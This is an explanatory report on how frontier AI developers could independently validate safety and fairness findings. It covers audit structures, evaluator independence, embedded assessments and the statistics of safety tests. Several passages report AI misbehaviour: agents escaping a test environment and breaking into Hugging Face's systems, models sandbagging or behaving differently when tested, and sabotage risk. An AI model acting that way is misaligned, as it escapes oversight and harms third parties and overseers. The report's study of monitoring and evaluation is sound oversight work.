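# Independent validation of safety and fairness findings at frontier AI developers

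## What an independent validation function is

An independent validation function is a group of people, separate from the team that tested a model, whose job is to find out whether that team's conclusions are right. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually test a new model before release. Suppose a testing team reports that its model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon, and that the company can therefore release it. The team has worked on the model for months and knows it better than anyone else does, but its members would also like to see it released. The validators would check whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the dangerous ability, and whether the test questions resemble what an attacker would ask.

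A *finding* is a recorded conclusion about a model or safeguard, together with the evidence for it. A *safety finding* concerns whether a model can cause serious harm, or whether something keeps it from doing so. The report on biological weapons contains one. A *fairness finding* concerns whether a model or safeguard treats groups of people differently without good reason. For example, a team might conclude that its filter against dangerous chemistry questions refuses harmless questions in Arabic no more often than in English. The *validation function* consists of people separate from the model's developers who test both kinds of finding and say whether they hold.

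### Four activities that resemble validation

The developer first runs its own tests, which produce the finding. The testers cannot independently check their own work, however careful they are.

Internal audit is a company unit that reports to the board of directors and checks whether the company's controls work as claimed. Validation is one of those controls, so internal audit checks it too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a commitment that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made in its 2025 safety policy to have a third party review its compliance about once a year. The review would cover only whether staff had followed the procedure. Validation asks a different question, whether the findings are correct, and a company could pass a review like Anthropic's while releasing a model based on a mistaken finding.

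Outside evaluation is testing by an organisation that is not part of the developer, with whatever access the developer grants. A regulator examines whether the developer has complied with the law. In California, for example, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework. A company may satisfy officials that it kept its promises and still be wrong about its model.

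| Activity | Who does it | Whom they report to | Question they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own testing | The team behind the model or safeguard | Heads of research or product | What can the model do, and do the safeguards hold? |
| Validation | People who had no part in building it | A senior risk executive, with a route to the board | Is the team's finding right? |
| Internal audit | A separate unit under a chief audit executive | The board, usually its audit committee | Do the company's checks work as claimed? |
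| Outside evaluation | Another organisation | Whoever commissioned it, sometimes also the public | What does an outsider find with the access on offer? |
| Regulatory examination | Government officials | The regulator | Has the company met its legal duties? |

Two of these groups can run the same test on the same model for different purposes. An auditor recalculates a risk estimate to learn whether the company's method deserves trust, while a validator does so to check whether that particular estimate is right, ideally before anyone acts on it.

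### The three lines model

Large companies outside AI have a standard way to divide this work, called the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors published its version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes how the model would work at an AI company.

The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage its risks as part of that job. At a frontier developer, these are the research and product teams. The second line provides expertise they lack, and monitors and challenges how they handle risk. Schuett places a risk management team in the second line, under a chief risk officer, together with lawyers and compliance staff who advise but don't make decisions. The third line is internal audit, which judges the work of the other two and reports to the board.

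Validation is normally a second-line function. Validators work within management, each examining a particular finding, and they need enough technical knowledge to argue with the people who produced it. The second line is expected both to help research teams and to challenge their work, and these duties conflict. Someone who helped the research team design its biological-risk test has a stake in that test and will be a poor judge of it a month later. A company that wants both help and challenge from its second line should assign them to different people, at least for any one model.

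The same goes for a developer's safety team if its members build the safeguards, since they are then builders too. Schuett also leans against giving second-line duties to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management.

Outside evaluators do not fit neatly into any one line. In the Institute's diagram, external assurance providers have their own box beside the company. But an evaluator who reruns a safety test before release at the risk team's request is doing second-line work. If internal auditors commission an outside review, as Schuett expects they sometimes will, the evaluator is helping the third line. Arndorfer and Minto, writing about banks, proposed a fourth line for external auditors and supervisory authorities, but Schuett notes others' objection that more lines would overcomplicate the model.

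It is probably more useful to ask who commissions an evaluator's work and who controls what happens to the result. Developers have promised very little on the second point. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference, and all twelve companies they examined scored zero.

Mistral, a French developer that publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that open models under independent scrutiny are the check on a few firms deciding in private what is safe for everyone. Open weights let outsiders test a developer's finding, but only after release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. Such testing therefore comes too late for a finding about whether to release the model at all.

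The three lines model is widely used, but there is little good evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole helps companies reduce risk. Critics he cites argue that second-line staff are too close to the people pursuing profit, often lack the skill to challenge the first line, and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. A validation function has to avoid these problems, and an organisation chart is not good evidence that it does.

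### Schuett's case for the third line

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should each set up an internal audit team. Schuett calls them AGI labs because they aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. He found no public sign of an internal audit team at any of the three, although banks, airlines and the big technology companies all seemed to have one.

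Schuett starts with the board of directors, which is legally responsible for overseeing risk and can replace the chief executive. But many directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, and an executive may have reasons to slant that information. Schuett's example is a head of research who plays down the risks of a release that would help their career. A report from the chief risk officer only partly solves this problem, because that officer is an executive too. Internal auditors can tell the directors how far to trust the other reports, because they report directly to the board and senior managers cannot interfere with their work.

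Schuett argues against relying on outside auditors alone, because their audits are usually snapshots in time and developers may withhold sensitive material from them, such as details of unfinished research. He wants both internal and external audits, with the external ones as a complement.

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4. Schuett thinks it plausible that internal auditors would have found flaws in some of the assessment methods, and that fixing them could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, but executives racing competitors may disagree.

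The argument about directors who depend on the people they oversee seems sound, but the evidence for internal audit is weaker. Studies from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but Schuett concedes that those results do not match the benefits he hopes for at AI companies and might not carry over anyway. He also cites a survey in which 86% of 51 experts agreed that AGI labs should have an internal audit team, but the survey does not measure whether such teams work.

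Auditing does not make validation unnecessary. The two can overlap, since Schuett proposes that auditors recalculate risk estimates themselves and sometimes hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. But auditors assess how the company manages risk, and he advises against tying their schedule to model releases. Without validators, even a developer with excellent auditors might learn some weeks after a release that nobody had checked the finding behind it.

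### What developers have put in writing

After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists accountability among the elements they share, meaning that the companies say they intend to set up internal and external oversight.

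The frameworks differ in how much detail and commitment they give to back up the intention. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the practice, 25% that it addresses the practice partially and with little detail, and 50% that it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed the scores across all companies.

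Three criteria directly concern validation: an internal audit function involved in AI governance, a central risk function, and designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk. The table gives the scores of five leading developers and of three other companies that had or tied for the highest score on one of these criteria.

| Company | Internal audit | Central risk function | People who can challenge |
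|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 50% |

Some of the higher scores look less convincing on inspection. Microsoft earned its 50% by placing its framework under the company's general governance procedures, including internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only compliance with procedure. NVIDIA's 50% for challenge is based on interviews with engineering teams about capabilities and threats. That looks generous, since interviews gather information but don't make anyone responsible for disagreeing. G42, an Emirati company, has a governance board that could plausibly challenge management. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI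 helped to write G42's framework.

OpenAI comes closest to a validation function on paper. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which can also decide without the group.

Anthropic is harder to place. Its Responsible Scaling Officer is an executive who approves relevant training and deployment decisions and oversees the safety policy. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having such an officer, the highest score on that criterion, but could not tell whether the role belongs to the first or second line of defense. The distinction matters because a person who approves a release cannot also be the independent check on it.

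Meta and NVIDIA both score 0% for internal audit, although both have internal audit teams, according to Schuett. Their scores therefore mean that their published frameworks do not connect these teams to AI risk. Stelling and colleagues assessed published commitments at face value, so a developer that breaks its promises could score well, and strong unpublished practices would not raise a score. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's practices match its commitments without independent auditing.

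The scores also depend on the raters' judgment. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports an earlier round of SaferAI scores, in which five companies got 0% for a central risk function, as the five leading developers did in December. But the best score for challenge fell from 75% in July 2025 to 50% in December. OpenAI probably held the top score both times, and it had not updated its framework since April 2025, so the raters probably changed their minds.

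Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since issued new versions of their safety frameworks, in the spring of 2026, and SaferAI updated its ranking that July. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the newer frameworks. It uses SaferAI's indicators, but a separate panel of seven experts assigned the grades. For safety frameworks, the panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D, and it failed DeepSeek and Mistral.

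A letter grade for a whole framework cannot show whether internal audit has improved. The index's recommendations suggest that the old gaps persist. It recommends that Google DeepMind establish an executive risk officer and independent audit, that Meta set up auditing mechanisms for its framework, and that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

Very little of this concerns fairness. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic harm, so a company could get a perfect governance score without anyone checking its fairness findings.

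### What the function needs

A validation team changes little unless the company gives it independence, challenge and escalation. Independence means that the reviewers had no part in building the model or producing the finding, do not report to the people who did, and lose nothing by disagreeing with them. The reviewers can be employees or outsiders. Challenge, which bank supervisors call "effective challenge", means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Escalation means that reviewers can always take an unresolved objection to a higher authority.

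## Independence from the developers

A reviewer can be independent of a developer in some respects and dependent on it in others, so each respect should be judged separately. In June 2026 METR (2026) published what it called an independent evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI had not paid for it, and according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the nonprofit accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessments. But METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

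### The parts of independence

A developer that appoints its own reviewer can pick an evaluator known for mild reports. Evaluators who hope for more work know this, so they have an incentive to report favourable findings even if the developer never asks for them.

Payment can also compromise an evaluator's independence. A fee that depends on the result is the obvious danger, but even a flat fee can be a problem if one developer provides most of an evaluator's income. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on a single developer. Developers can also compensate evaluators with free computing power or early access to models.

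The scope of a review is what the reviewer may examine and for how long. Developers often let evaluators choose their methods but keep control of the scope. OpenAI, for instance, described its outside testing in 2025 as open-ended work in which teams use their own methods. A team free to use any method can still miss a problem if it has only three days or if the developer gives it the wrong version of the model.

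Reviewers also need protection from dismissal. An employee who annoys the research team can lose a promotion or a job. An outside evaluator is even easier to remove, because the developer can choose not to invite it back.

The reporting line determines who hears a validator's findings first. A validator who reports to the head of research has to take bad news to the person whose project it will delay. Reporting to a risk executive or a board committee avoids this, provided the head of research cannot edit the report first.

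The reviewer may have other conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the developer, doing other business with it, or hoping for a job there. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people with the right technical skills often come from AI companies and may hold shares they cannot yet sell.

An outsider could check most aspects of a validator's independence from documents: the appointment letter, the budget, the scope agreement, the contract's termination clause and a declaration of interests. Friendships and past working relationships are harder to trace. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that ties between evaluators and the companies they assess can be personal as well as commercial.

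### Employees or outsiders

A developer also has to decide whether its reviewers should be employees. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) compares three ways of staffing internal audit. An in-house team consists of employees. In a co-sourced team, an internal chief audit executive sets the plan and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. In an outsourced team, another company supplies nearly all the auditors, and the developer keeps only someone to coordinate them.

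| Risk, as Gomez and colleagues rate it | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little independence | Medium | Low | Low |
| Too little expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Leaks of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
| High cost or inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

In-house auditors have the best access. They work inside the developer's secure systems, so no confidential information has to leave the company, and they stay long enough to see whether teams fix the problems they promised to fix. But outsiders may dismiss their work as the company assessing itself. If the company recruits them from its safety teams, they may also audit controls that they designed.

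Outsourcing has roughly the opposite effects. An audit firm can start quickly and brings experience from other clients, and the public tends to trust it more. But the developer must either send the firm very sensitive material or restrict the audit so much that it loses value. The firm's staff may know less about AI than the people they audit, and the firm may also want to sell the developer consulting. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

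Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, partly because it lets the developer show its most sensitive evidence only to internal auditors. Their example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This approach protects secrets, but it seems a poor model for validation. A validator has to judge whether a finding is right, and an outsider who can't see the evidence is mostly trusting the developer's account of it.

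The ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on auditing standards and practice in other industries. They apply to internal audit, whereas validators normally report to an executive instead of the board, so an in-house validation team probably deserves a lower independence rating than the "medium" in the table.

Outsourced auditors probably don't deserve a "low" for this risk either. Gomez and colleagues cite surveys in which people trust assurance more when it comes from outside, and they warn that commercial conflicts can undermine that trust. But the surveys measure how independent the auditors look, not whether outside auditors are more accurate.

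### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

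The economists randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old system. Plants under the new rules no longer chose their auditors; the scheme assigned them at random. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee large enough to cover the cost of actually taking the measurements. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks more closely.

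Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

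Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. The reduction matters because accurate reports are of little use if nobody acts on them.

Being outsiders did not make the old auditors in Gujarat honest. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator gives that evaluator the same incentive to report favorable results. However, the experiment does not show which of the new rules helped most, because the plants received them as a package. It therefore does not directly support changing who pays evaluators while still letting developers choose them.

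Parts of the package would be hard to apply to AI developers. Back-checks work when there is an accepted way to measure what is being audited, as there is for soot in a chimney. There is no accepted way to measure whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so two honest evaluators may disagree. Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors, but there are few AI evaluators and they have different specialities. Finally, the plants had a regulator that could punish them, while a developer that receives an unwelcome report may face nothing comparable.

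A second team should be able to check some of an evaluator's work by regrading a random sample of its test transcripts or repeating some of the tests. This would catch careless or slanted scoring, but it might not reveal that the evaluator had chosen easy tests. An evaluator who wanted to please a developer could do this and would have little need to invent results.

### The appointments of autumn 2026

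Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through a remote connection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two reviews in which outside evaluators worked inside a developer. In March, one employee of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

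In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Anthropic announced its first appointment on 18 September and OpenAI announced four on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject of the review | Limit on the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Models' abilities and behaviour, and their safeguards | Many details still open at the announcement |
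| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff the team can speak to |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and the company's monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal of October |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
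| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Accenture, a consulting company, is the most questionable choice. Anthropic (2025) had already formed a joint business group with Accenture and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses adopt the models that its Faculty subsidiary is supposed to criticise. Days earlier, it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). The OpenAI partnership might make Accenture less likely to favour Anthropic over a rival, but it also gives Accenture more reason to want AI to sell well. According to NPR, neither company's press release on the evaluation work addressed the possible conflict.

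Anthropic also pays for the work. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The deal isn't exclusive, and Anthropic was also talking to METR about a pilot that METR would fund itself.

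Evaluators have tried to agree on their own standards. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has set minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. These are probably the same conditions as those in a public letter that more than 100 researchers signed on 18 September, the day of Anthropic's announcement. According to AFP, the letter requires at least that AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, that they have no other significant commercial business with it, and that its pay does not depend on its findings.

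Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. The OpenAI evaluators are harder to judge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR usually refuses payment too, and did so for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But METR uses free access and computing credits from AI companies in its research, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have also questioned its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

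Goodfire looks more like a supplier. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks its assignment resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be valuable, but helping OpenAI's researchers debug their training runs assists the first line and should not count as validation.

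The letter's conditions deal with ownership, money and other business. They do not cover who chooses the evaluator, sets the scope or can end the arrangement, and developers kept most of their power in these areas. Both companies picked their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Vetting people who will see trade secrets is reasonable, but a company could use it to keep out a difficult critic unless it had to justify each refusal.

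The restrictions on scope drew the most criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's control over access and interviews, and to the different terms it had given each evaluator. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share that reason with them. Transluce did not obtain that right, but it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

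OpenAI's agreements with evaluators are short, so it won't need to dismiss anyone. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027 but hasn't settled the details with OpenAI. Transluce therefore has a reason to keep OpenAI content during the pilot, even though it takes no money. For nonprofit evaluators, the promise of future access may be a stronger incentive than a fee.

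Transluce has the clearest reporting line. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if OpenAI removes some of them from the public version.

### Does rigour matter more?

Some people would argue that this attention to structure is misplaced, because a finding is right or wrong regardless of who pays the reviewer, and an independent evaluator with a bad test will still give a bad answer. US bank supervisors' 2026 guidance leans toward this view. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, recommends third-party assessment "where appropriate" and values it for independent methods and extra expertise, which are matters of technical quality. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on designing tests that validly measure what a model can do.

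The quality of evaluations is a concern. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood were financially independent of OpenAI, but Charnock and colleagues report that the two organizations could not query the model involved and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

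Yet several of these weaknesses came from the developer's control over the review. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio cut back its plans and received four. The AI Evaluator Forum's disclosure standard, AEF-1, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI's control over the schedule limited how much testing SecureBio could do, regardless of the quality of its scientists or tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

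Rigour and independence are difficult to separate. The Gujarat auditors presumably knew how to measure soot, but many didn't do it honestly until their incentives changed. Changing incentives would do little, however, to help an evaluator who has no good test to run. A developer that says it prefers rigour to structure should be willing to give its reviewers enough time and access to be rigorous.

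The shortage of qualified people is a more serious objection. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that the industry now expects to rescue it. Gomez and colleagues note that people who understand both frontier AI and auditing are scarce. Strict independence rules could exclude many of them, since the best candidates have often worked for a developer or hope to. A company might then have to choose between an expert with a conflict of interest and an independent auditor who lacks expertise.

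### Ways to limit the conflicts

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a standard under which they should report their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's lost day became public this way. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Evaluators are also writing their own rules, since the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce. That may be unavoidable while nobody else has written any. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the European Union's AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications it should require of outside evaluators.

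Cooling-off periods restrict what people can do before or after a review. Gomez and colleagues recommend them for staff who move into internal audit, so that nobody audits controls they recently designed. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job at the developer, which would reduce the temptation to impress a future employer. Charnock and colleagues instead see cooling-off periods as a way to protect the developer's secrets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "cool off periods" among its protocols. If these only keep evaluators from joining a rival, they would protect OpenAI's secrets but would not make the evaluators more independent of OpenAI.

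Rotation replaces reviewers before they become too attached to the people they review. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partners who lead and review a public company's audit to rotate every five years, although the audit firm can stay. But a new team needs time to learn a developer's systems, and Gomez and colleagues see continuity as one of the main advantages of an in-house function. With so few evaluators available, changing some members of a team at a time would probably be better than replacing the whole organisation.

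Pooled funding would address the problem that the Gujarat experiment most directly examined. Koivula and Tlaie cite Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal brewery explosion in 1865. It became the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now inspect cars, medical devices and other things. Industry money can evidently support serious inspection when many companies share the cost.

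A pooled fund for AI evaluators would work best if its managers also chose the evaluator for each review. If Anthropic paid into the fund and then told its managers to hire Accenture, Anthropic would still be choosing its own evaluator. In-house validators need a different arrangement, since they will always be on the developer's payroll. A board committee could appoint their head, approve their budget and be the only body able to dismiss them.

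Even a well-run pool could not copy Gujarat's random assignment any time soon, because too few teams would be qualified to check some findings. The pool might include several teams able to test a model's hacking skills, but only one or two with the biologists needed to check a finding about biological weapons.

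## How a reviewer checks a safety finding

Suppose a developer concludes that its safeguards stop a new model from helping people make chemical weapons. Its testers sent the model 300 requests for forbidden help, and the model gave none. A reviewer, however independent, has to work out whether the conclusion follows from the tests.

There is no settled method for checking a safety finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the standards for outside assessment of AI companies nascent, but published reviews and proposals suggest a sensible order of work. The reviewer first restates the claim exactly, lists the assumptions behind it, inspects the test design and reruns a sample of the tests. The reviewer then tries tests the developer did not choose, checks whether the safeguard works in live use, and records what remains unknown.

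### The claim and its assumptions

A reviewer cannot check a claim like "the safeguards work" without knowing which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, what sort of attacker they had in mind and what they counted as forbidden help. The developer may have shown only that one version, with its filters on, refused 300 short requests in English. The reviewer also needs to know what failure rate the developer would accept, preferably before anyone looks at the results, because it is easy to pick a convenient figure afterwards.

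METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports begin by restating the claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) restates the claim that two Claude models pose a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It also makes clear that the claim covers future models within a stated scope. That part needs separate evidence because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

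The reviewer should also record which version of the developer's report they reviewed. Otherwise, the developer could rewrite a weak passage after the review, and readers might not know what the reviewer had criticized. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of the differences.

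In the chemical weapons example, the developer has assumed at least that:

- customers will get the same model and filters that the testers used;
- the test requests resemble what attackers will send;
- whoever graded the answers, often another AI model, can recognise forbidden help;
- the 300 tests were independent of one another;
- the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

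For each assumption, the reviewer asks what evidence supports it and whether the finding would survive without it.

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's conclusion holds for one part of a company but not for the whole. A developer usually runs many versions of a model, including internal ones with wider permissions, and the version under review may behave better than the others. A model that refuses a request in a chat may still help with it as one component of a system that works through a task in many steps. Even excellent filters on the public product give no protection if someone steals the model's weights and runs the model without the filters.

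Reviewers often have to rely on the developer's answers to their questions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. A checklist takes little effort and commits the developer to specific statements, but the reviewer still has to trust that those statements are true.

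### What 300 clean tests can show

Even if every assumption holds, 300 tests without a failure do not show that the model never fails. Let *p* be the model's true failure rate. The model passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

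(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 tests, *p* is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A model that gave forbidden help once in every 100 requests would therefore be unlikely to pass all 300 tests. But a model that did so once in every 1,000 would pass about 74% of the time, so the tests can barely distinguish it from one that never did.

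Whether a 1% bound is good enough depends on how many attempts attackers will make and how bad one success would be. If they sent 100,000 requests, a 1% failure rate would mean about 1,000 forbidden answers. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure (solving the same equation for *n* gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999)). If the model fails once, the developer needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no second failure.

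Poor test design can easily make these figures unreliable. If the testers wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, they may have only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound could be as high as 9.5%. Even if all 300 tests are independent, a grader that misses half of the forbidden answers doubles the bound from about 1% to about 2%.

METR found similar flaws in part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

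A flawed test can also make a model look less capable than it is. The team behind ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, estimates that nobody can complete 30–40% of the tasks in the intended way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A model that scored 60% on such a benchmark might have solved nearly every solvable task.

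### Why more tests may not help

The 1% and 1-in-10,000 figures apply only to requests like the ones in the tests. Attackers keep trying until something works, then reuse it and tell other people, so their requests are not a random sample. If one approach always gets past the safeguard but the developer's tests contain no example of it, the developer could run 30,000 tests without a failure, and an attacker who knew the approach would still succeed every time.

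A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. It could then refuse forbidden requests during the tests and answer them afterwards. In a test of its abilities, it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. More tests of the same kind would only produce more misleading results.

The usual defence is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning and judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the most advanced models still depended on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. But refusing a request is not a hard task, and a model might be able to do it selectively without writing anything revealing. This defence is therefore probably weaker for the 300 refusals than for a difficult hacking test.

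### Rerunning old tests and adding new ones

The reviewer should next rerun a random sample of the developer's tests, drawn from a complete list of the tests the developer ran. The complete list matters more than the rerun, because if the developer ran 400 tests and reported only the best 300, all 300 might give the same results again, and the rerun wouldn't reveal the missing 100. Since the sample is small, the reviewer can also read every transcript in it and regrade the answers.

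New tests are more likely to reveal something the developer missed. For the chemical weapons finding, the reviewer might try long conversations and other languages, and bring in people who know chemistry. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors work in an environment where the developer cannot see or influence the tests, so that it can't prepare its next model for them. METR's 2026 study of agents at four developers also went beyond fixed benchmarks. It included eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

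The reviewer should also test the model with its filters off. If the unfiltered model refuses most forbidden requests, an attacker has to defeat both the model and the filters. If it answers them readily, the whole finding depends on the filters, and the reviewer should spend most of the remaining time on them.

### The safeguard in live use

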